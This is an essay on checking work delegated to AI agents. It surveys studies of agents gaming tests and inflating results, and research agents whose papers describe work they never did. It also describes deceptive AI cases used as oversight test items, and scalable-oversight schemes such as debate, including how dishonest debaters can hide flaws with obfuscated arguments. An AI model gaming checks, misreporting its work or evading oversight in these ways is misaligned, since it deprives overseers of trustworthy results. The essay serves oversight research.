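Passing the same check can be much weaker evidence of honest success on harder tasks, even if the agent games the check no more often. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed honestly, 5% pass by gaming and the other 35% fail visibly. The person accepts the 65% that pass, and 1 in 13 of those is gamed. If honest success falls to 10% on harder tasks and gaming stays at 5%, the person accepts 15% of attempts, and 1 in 3 of those is gamed.

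Gaming may rise above 5% on harder tasks. Agents in ImpossibleBench gamed their tests more when they could retry after a failure, which suggests that some do so because their honest attempts failed. In the first example, 40% of attempts do not succeed honestly, and one in eight of these passes by gaming. If the same proportion holds on the harder tasks, gaming rises to about 11% of attempts, and more than half of the accepted results are bad.

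| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks, same gaming rate | Harder tasks, gaming rises with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Pass by gaming | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Visible failure | 35% | 85% | 79% |
| Accepted results that are bad | 1 in 13 | 1 in 3 | More than half |

Rerunning the agent until something passes does not help. In the middle column, that takes about seven attempts on average, and the result is still bad a third of the time. Splitting a job is also risky. If each of ten accepted parts independently has a 1 in 13 chance of being bad, all ten will be good only 45% of the time.

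To keep bad results to 1 in 20, gaming must stay below about 3.2% of attempts on the easier tasks and 0.5% on the harder ones. A monitor that catches 60% of gaming, about the share Opus 4 caught on repository tasks, would reduce bad results from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, provided it never rejected honest work.

Cursor, a coding-tool company that also sells its own model, found a gap of this kind in a public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.16% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks under the standard set-up, in which agents could reach known fixes, and 82.03% under a stricter one. If the stricter score reflects what the model can do without the known fixes, about one in ten of the original passes should not have counted.

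Gaming can also distort estimates of how large a task an agent can handle. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Someone who trusted every pass could therefore conclude that the model can handle tasks more than twenty times as long as its results without cheating would support. Discarding the cheated runs left no data for several of the long tasks, and METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

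### Whether larger tasks invite more gaming

A long task gives an agent more time to find a weakness in the check and lets it skip more work by exploiting one. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found that attempts to exploit the tests used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Some attempts took 30 or 40 steps, which a short task might not allow. On 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, at least one agent attempted an exploit, but no exploit earned a reward, so well-defended checks can work even on large tasks.

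*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on task size. It gave agents 30 programs to write, from a simple data format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, for instance, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The written instructions required the combinations to work, so an honest and competent agent should pass both sets.

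Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the program. The gap between visible and hidden test scores, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

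*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad for the question here. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up stored answers. But an agent that builds each feature in good faith and fails to make them work together produces the same kind of gap. The Zstd agents similarly wrote weak tests without intending to deceive. Size also explained only about a fifth of the variation. The result is strong evidence that passing visible tests means less for larger programs, but much weaker evidence that agents cheat more on them.

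On ImpossibleBench's repository tasks, by contrast, agents gamed the tests more often in impossible versions of easy tasks than in impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can take even a shortcut, and understanding it takes longer in a hard task. All of these tasks were small changes to existing software, though, so they are little evidence of how often an agent would game tests when writing a whole program.

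None of these studies both varied task size alone, keeping the agent, its tools and the quality of the tests the same, and counted deliberate gaming separately from honest failure, so it is unknown whether agents game their tests more often as tasks get larger. The laboratories' figures do not settle this question either, since Anthropic lists very long runs and impossible tasks among the likely blind spots of its own behavioural audit.

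## Research and document work, where checks are slow or need judgement

A test suite returns a result within minutes, though an agent may game it. No program can determine whether a research paper answers its question, or whether a long contract still means the same thing after an agent has edited it. Someone who knows the subject has to read the work, which may take days.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published an account of running one agent set-up on both kinds of work. He singles out *easy-and-cheap-to-verify* software tasks, for which an agent can easily write good tests, running them takes few resources, and the results show what to fix next. Most involve precisely specified command-line programs.

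Greenblatt thinks easy checks help in two ways. Developers can use tasks with such checks to train models and measure progress, and the agent can run the check as it works and correct its own mistakes. His impression is that agents do far worse on tasks that developers can check during training but the agent cannot easily check for itself, and only somewhat worse still when developers cannot readily check the work either. If he is right, being able to correct mistakes along the way matters more than being trained on tasks that developers can check.

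### Greenblatt's estimates and trials

In March 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a personal estimate that the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years for tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no ideas that aren't already on the internet. The estimate assumes that the agent can spend about as much as it would cost to have a person do the task. This horizon is around 20 times the one on METR's own tasks, whereas he had expected a factor of about four. He predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days.

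The 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks, since an agent tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. If failures were random, four attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would include at least one success 94% of the time. But when the agent fails the same task every time, more attempts don't help. Kwa, who worked on METR's measurements, warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate shorter tasks that must be done reliably and are hard to verify.

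Greenblatt's trials used software he had written to coordinate the agents.

| Work | Check | Progress, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Two software projects of 3 to 30 person-years each | Easy and cheap | 3 to 12 months of useful work on each |
| Improving an already well-optimised result in AI research | Easy and cheap | A few days to just over a week |
| Small AI safety projects | Needs judgement | Pieces of a day to a few weeks, if fairly straightforward |

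The agents finished neither software project. If Greenblatt's figures are right, they did between 1% and a third of each. One program nearly matched a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features, and the other was mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, some of which he reused elsewhere. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too soon. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice per day would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious to anyone who remembered the purpose of the project.

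Results on the AI research task were also easy to check, yet the agents got much less done. Tests could show whether an idea worked, but the agents were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which ones to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

In safety research, the biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made bad choices and thought some results were good when they were not. Greenblatt partly made up for this by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would, though this involved a lot of low-value effort. He has not said what the software projects or the research task were, so others cannot test his estimates of how long a person would have needed.

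### Whether a year of work is really many short jobs

In a reply to Greenblatt's post, one reader objected that these tasks go well partly because they are easy to divide. The reader proposed instead measuring a task's length by supposing that an unlimited supply of people each work on it for *T* hours and then leave for good. The length is the shortest *T* with which they could still finish the task.

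By this measure, rebuilding a program against a reference is a short task. A newcomer can choose one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code and confirm that nothing else has broken. The reader thought people with a few days each could complete such a project this way, even if it would take one person a year. They would also make many mistakes where there were no tests, and leave code that is hard to maintain. Programs rebuilt by agents have much the same faults. Carlini's C compiler, built over nearly 2,000 sessions that each began with no memory of the others, also fits this description.

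Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on the reader's measure. But he had assumed a budget no larger than what it would cost to have humans do the task, so an unlimited supply of people is not quite the right comparison. He suggested capping total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally need. He also argued that agents with such a short horizon could still have large effects, because they are very good at picking up a half-finished project from clear notes.

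When a job passes through a series of newcomers, the time lost depends on how much each has to learn. Suppose the job would take one person 250 days and each newcomer stays for five. The job takes about 313 working days if each newcomer spends one of the five days reading the notes, and 1,250 if each spends four.

Some knowledge never gets into the notes. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, from Second Thoughts, compares two systems its author worked on. The first version of Google Docs, which he helped create, took about one person-year, and three people could keep the whole system in their heads. A later system took about 100 person-years, and its engineers learned over years to look through a month of faults and spot one change that would prevent a whole category of them. An agent that fixes one fault and then loses its memory cannot learn to do this. The essay predates the long agent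 runs of 2026, but better tests would not remove the difficulty it describes.

The objection affects what we can infer from the software results. An agent that completes a year's worth of work that can be split into parts may still fail at a month of research in which each result changes what is worth trying next. Controlled trials have since tested agents on this kind of research.

### Two attempts to invent a training method

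Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether agents can rediscover something people have already found. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and worked without internet access. Each received 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors that train AI models, and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

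On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, although both had identified in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

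In this experiment a program could compute the score used as the check, but Owen and Bye still had to examine each result by hand. Someone delegating such work could first choose the winning method, then rerun it several times and count only the new scores. This would remove the advantage of a lucky run, but it takes more GPU time and does not show whether the method is new.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 was given the paper's text. None of them matched the original result, so besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble making a known idea work. This is only one technique, and others might be easier or harder to rediscover.

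### Papers graded by the people who asked the question

Most research has no target score, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on expert readers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU time to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

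The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines without help. But they drew conclusions that their experiments could not support. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal inside the model would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

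According to the logs, the agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after only five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, rejected it after a small experiment and moved on to a weaker one. They repeated this until they had little left worth publishing, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A second agent reviewed the research agents' finished papers as a referee would, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, including hand-picked examples. But it listed them beside minor complaints, and the research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An agent can fix a test that fails because of a missing space by editing one line, but replacing hand-picked examples may require collecting new data and starting again,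 which neither research agent did.

It is unclear whether the AI referee can tell good research from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues would need to test it on some good papers too.

The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. But some failures did not depend on anyone's opinion. Both papers ran to ten pages, one over the limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same problems.

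This kind of check is slow. Each grader spent months on the question before the trial, and a careful review takes days. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

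### Checking the records before the science

Checking a paper takes less work if an expert has written down in advance what an acceptable one must contain. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions it would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers on subjects such as plasma physics and computational chemistry.

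None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. A separate integrity check failed 114 of them (84%), most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code in their two cases and found no significant misrepresentation of this kind, so its frequency evidently varies with the task and the set-up.

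For someone who delegates research, the result suggests comparing a paper's figures with the experiment's logs before judging whether the experiment was worth doing, because the comparison usually takes less expertise. In this benchmark, that check would have left a scientist with 21 papers to read instead of 135. Those 21 would still have needed a scientist, since each failed at least one condition. The conditions are also only a minimum, so a paper could meet them all and still be dull or mistaken.

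In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, which took more effort than grading an ordinary benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, so an employee who receives such work still has to find out which criteria it missed.

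### When the attempts are too poor to grade

A task may look impossible to check because current models are so bad at it. One researcher argued this in August 2026 after asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce the same experiment. In the experiment, a small program identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

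The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met. The count rose from GPT-3.5 onward, but judging attempts only as right or wrong made success look sudden, because nearly all of them failed until GPT-5. Some of the later failures were subtle. In one, a missing minus sign made the two players cooperate when they should have competed.

In 2023 the list would hardly have separated better attempts from worse ones, because they were all so far from correct. Once models began to produce partly working versions, the same 14 requirements could be used to rank them. The researcher concluded that some research tasks may now seem uncheckable for the same reason, and that models may be improving at them before anyone finds the results useful.

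This is a good reason to record partial progress, but the example is an easy case. The original experiment had been public since 2018, so the researcher knew what a correct version had to contain. Nobody could have written a similar list for the question about personas without first doing much of the research. The conditions in *Into the Unknown* come closer to a list for unsolved problems, and a specialist had to write each set.

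The agents' scores will soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Better papers could make checking harder for a time, because a reader can dismiss a bad paper quickly but has to study a plausible one.

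### Measuring damage to documents

An agent asked to reorganise a long document may do so and also change a figure on page 30. To rule out such changes, the user would have to compare the whole document with the original, which could take longer than making the edit.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a way to measure such damage without anyone reading the results. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For an accounting ledger, a test might go like this:

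1. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, without seeing the original, the model merges the files back into one ledger in order of date.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. If the model made no mistakes, they match.
4. The model carries on from its own result with another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

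Ten such pairs make a chain of 20 edits. This method applies the round-trip property test from the Zstd experiment to documents. It has a similar weakness, because a model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score. The researchers confirmed that the models had attempted the edits, and they excluded edits that a model could reverse just by deleting what it had added.

The comparison has to count serious differences as errors but not harmless ones. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter is the same as 200 g, but 800 g ruins the dish. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate comparison program for each of the 52 kinds of document. They had also tried general-purpose measures, including a language model as judge, but these explained at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

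The table shows how much of the document's content survived. A severe failure is a loss of at least ten percentage points in one pair of edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Chains with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

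The three strongest models lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Newer models are now available and probably do better, given that 16 months separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4.

Severe failures account for about 80% of the damage. Between these failures, the models often edited almost perfectly, which makes a short trial misleading. With GPT-5.4, 86% of chains had no severe failure in the first pair of edits, but more than half had at least one by the end. A short trial doesn't rank models reliably either. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits, GPT-5 had kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 had kept 64%.

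Python code was the main exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still had at least 98% of it intact, the level that Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 kinds of work. The models could not run tests during these edits, so Greenblatt's point about agents correcting themselves cannot explain the difference. His point about training might explain it, because developers can check code automatically, but so might the large amount of Python in the text that models learn from.

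Giving models tools did not help. GPT-5.4 kept 68.3% of the content when it used a simple agent program that could read and write files and run code, compared with 71.5% without it. The researchers had left out jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and they note that a better agent program might do more with the same tools.

### How much of a document to hand over

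Longer documents lost more of their content. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), but only 59.9% in documents ten times as long. These figures suggest that editing a long document in ten separate parts, where possible, would reduce the loss from about 40% to about 9%. This approach would suit rewording paragraphs or changing a date format, but not sorting entries into categories or merging files, because the agent has to see the whole document to do those. They were also among the hardest edits for models. GPT-5.4 kept more of the content when it wasn't given irrelevant files (77.8% instead of 71.5%).

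The damage also depends on how long a person waits before checking. Most of it comes from occasional large failures, so a person who checked after every edit could return to the last good copy and lose only one edit. Real work often has no reverse instruction that could be used to check the result, and running one would double the number of edits and introduce more mistakes. But some documents have properties that an edit should not change. If an agent splits a ledger by type of expense, the number of entries and their total should stay the same, and a person can quickly confirm both in a spreadsheet.

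Counting entries would have caught many of the weaker models' mistakes, because those models mostly deleted content. The strongest models more often kept an entry but got it wrong. Checking the total would catch a changed amount, but not a payment attributed to the wrong person. A short story has no total to check, so its author has to compare the versions line by line or accept that some sentences may have changed.

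## Splitting work so that people can judge the parts

Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how people can supervise AI on work that is too large or too difficult for them to judge directly. Several of their schemes split the work into parts that a person can judge. This resembles Google DeepMind's contract-first decomposition, except that a person's verdict replaces a precise test. Most of the schemes use the verdicts to train a model, so people don't have to judge every result.

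### OpenAI's summaries of summaries

An early test used whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it worked in stages:

1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of some 450 words each, and the model summarised every passage.
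2. The program joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group.
3. The model then summarised those summaries, usually reaching a single summary of the book after two more rounds.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two it had written. Anyone who judged the summary of a group compared it with the shorter summaries the model had worked from, without seeing the original passages.

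People took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, which together is over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took. In the time it took to produce 100,000 comparisons and example summaries, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

The method saves time because people judge only a sample of the parts. Comparing two summaries of one passage took about four minutes, including reading the passage. Doing this for all 200 passages of a book would take over 13 hours, about as long as reading and summarising the book. The method therefore suits a developer who is training a model to summarise many books. Someone with one summary to check saves less time, although they can trace a doubtful sentence back through the levels to the passage it came from.

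To judge the final summaries, OpenAI still needed people who had read the books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per book, the reading alone would have taken about 960 hours. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. The human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average.

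### What got lost between passages

Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because mistakes from every stage accumulated. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

The summaries left out other information because it didn't look important in any single passage. A novelist may show two people falling in love through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only once the reader knows the ending. The model also confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

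If a detail has a 50% chance of surviving each of four rounds of summarising, it reaches the final summary about 6% of the time. The person who judges the last round can't notice that a detail was lost in an earlier round, because it isn't in the text they are reading. Every judge could therefore approve the summary they check even if the final one leaves out the book's main theme.

Wu and colleagues considered letting judges and models refer to the original text, but their models could not take in enough of it. Newer models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need to work in stages, but a judge who has not read the book still needs a way to find what the summary left out.

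### Sharing the parts of a question

Most questions don't divide into obvious parts the way a book divides into passages. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split many kinds of questions into parts, then asked people to answer the parts the model was unsure about. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long reading passages and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. Over 400 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered the questions.

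On the main set of 952 test questions, the model got 68.9% right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. Using each side's confidence to choose between the two answers raised the score only to 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

The researchers then tried splitting on the questions that the model was least sure about:

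1. GPT-5-mini divided a question into parts, about nine on average. It answered each part and stated its confidence.
2. A person answered the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80%, which was about a fifth of them.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

The table shows the number of correct answers. "People alone" means a majority vote of people who saw the whole question.

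| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding in several steps | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

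Splitting worked best on fact-finding, where the parts did not depend on one another. For example, to identify a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, a person can look up each date separately. People answered almost half of the parts in these questions. But there were only 20 questions, so the improvement from 9 to 11 could easily be chance.

The result on long reading passages is weaker evidence than it looks. Splitting the work led to four more correct answers than people got alone, but people answered only 0.5% of the parts, and the model scored the same on its own.

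Splitting did badly when the answer depended on considering several things together. Some of the science questions required combining several clues about a molecule's structure. On some of them, the model answered every part with at least 90% confidence, so no person had to answer any part, but it still reached the wrong conclusion. In some logic puzzles, it translated each statement into symbols but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

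The people were not specialists and the model was weak by late 2026 standards, so experts with a better model might do well on the science questions, but the failure on deception had a different cause.

### How the question about deception disappeared

In the deception questions, people and the model read a conversation or a record of an AI assistant's work and decided whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split this question into ten parts about weeds, ground-cover plants, keeping cats away and similar topics, but none of them addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

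In another case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 parts about spreadsheet columns, payment checks and other details of the work. It answered them all confidently and left nothing for a person to do.

Random guessing would get all 17 yes-or-no questions wrong only about once in 131,000 attempts. The combined answers either consistently missed the deception or did not answer the question at all. When people instead saw the whole conversation, along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each, their majority vote was right on 13 of the 17 questions.

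Across all 122 questions, showing people the model's answers raised individual accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

Xu and colleagues propose identifying the type of question before splitting it. For questions about deception, they would instruct the model to create parts about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour in each section fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not tested either idea.

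Asking separate questions about each section could still miss a pattern spread across several. A tutor might ask about a user's colleagues in one message and for an email address much later, and both requests could look harmless. The proposal also depends on somebody suspecting deception, and a person who delegates gardening advice would normally check only the gardening content.

### Judging only the disputed step

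*Debate* reduces the number of parts that a person has to judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it. They narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a person to decide, and the AI that is right about that point wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic objects to one step, which calls a library function. The code's author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The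 judge can now settle the dispute by finding out which version the company runs, without reading the program.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and the debaters halve the disputed part each round, they reach a single step in ten rounds without having to write out the rest. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an argument that people could follow may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

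Carlini's agents narrowed down compiler faults in a similar way, but they could run a test at each step, whereas in debate the critic has to know which half to challenge.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this requirement was a serious problem. They had run debates between people, often about physics, and had dealt with several simpler tricks, such as by introducing a more structured format when debaters gave evasive answers. But dishonest debaters could still construct *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

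Prime numbers provide a simple example. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long has factors, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and makes two claims:

- the large number has no prime factor below X;
- the large number has no prime factor of X or above.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't tell which without knowing where a factor lies, and finding a factor may take far more computing power than either side has. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two and makes the same kind of claims about the halves.

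A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because finding factors is well known to be hard. The dishonest arguments about physics were harder to recognise. Debaters built them from a series of relevant claims, each with about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and complicated, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to rule for the honest side.

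No simple rule for the judge solves the problem. If the judge accepts an argument whenever the critic can't locate a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the critic says it must have a flaw somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

Checking steps at random does not help much. If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw, a judge who samples 20 steps finds it 2% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the judge would have to check 950 steps, which saves little work.

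Sampling works better when an argument can fail only if many steps are wrong. If overturning the conclusion requires 50 wrong steps, a sample of 20 steps includes at least one wrong step about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small or robust in this way, and that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

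One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to have the AI write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every possible objection. For the change to a program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read most of the argument.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate* removes the need to locate the flaw. A *prover* defends an answer, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right:

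1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover chooses one part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that part in the same way. The prover gains points if the new estimates differ from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
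5. When a part is small enough, a person judges it, and the scoring compares that verdict with the estimator's last probability.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's opening probability supports its answer.

Suppose a dishonest prover has a 1,000-step argument with one flaw that neither it nor the estimator can locate, and it splits the argument into ten parts in each round. The estimator correctly rates the conclusion as false, so it assigns each of the ten parts an equal chance of containing the flaw.

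| Round | Steps in each part | Estimated chance that a part is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% |

A person then judges whichever step the prover chooses. Suppose the prover always says the estimate was too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the step is right and the prover gains 0.001 points each time. In the remaining case, the step is flawed and the prover loses 0.999 points. The gains and the loss cancel out, so on average the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

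An honest prover can identify which parts are right, so it can do better against a dishonest estimator by always choosing the part whose estimate is furthest from the truth. The estimator must then either contradict that estimate in a later round or keep to it until a person judges the step. The prover gains points either way, and because more points are at stake in each round, this gain outweighs any earlier losses.

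### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator can still attack a correct argument if every step in it is essential. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but the estimator insists that one is wrong and gives the same probabilities as before. The honest prover can show only that the estimate for one step was 99.9% when it should have been 100%, so it gains 0.001 points per debate, compared with zero for the dishonest prover. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1,000 debates, so a person might as well check all 1,000 steps.

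The protocol therefore saves work only when the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

Suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works and 4 find that it doesn't. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 12 steps that all have to be right, each with the same 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of failure can reach 12%, so ρ is 12.

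The number of debates needed to train the AIs grows roughly as ρ^d, where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 1,000 debates when ρ is 10 and 64 when ρ is 4. An argument split into ten parts cannot have a ρ above 10, because the conclusion changes only if at least one part does. Arguments can be more or less stable, so the designer has to choose how fragile an argument the protocol will accept.

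Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, if it has a sufficiently stable argument and knows the right answer to every part.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable and neither side can find the flaw.

The protocol rejects an answer when the prover has only a fragile argument for it, even if the answer is right. A user would lose some good work but would not have to accept false claims. For the change to a program, a prover could make its argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the argument does not depend on any one of them.

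The guarantees concern average payoffs over many debates, so a person who uses a single debate to check one result can still get a wrong verdict. As with OpenAI's book summaries, the saving mainly benefits a developer who is training a model.

The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The bound in the proof grows eightfold with each extra part, which gives a factor of more than a billion for ten parts. The researchers therefore assume that each split produces only a few parts. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it uses the correct answers to construct one, so in practice developers would have to find one through training.

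The main theorem needed repair because an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who joined the paper after that preprint found and fixed the error, and a version from July 2026 contains the correction.

### Debate in practice

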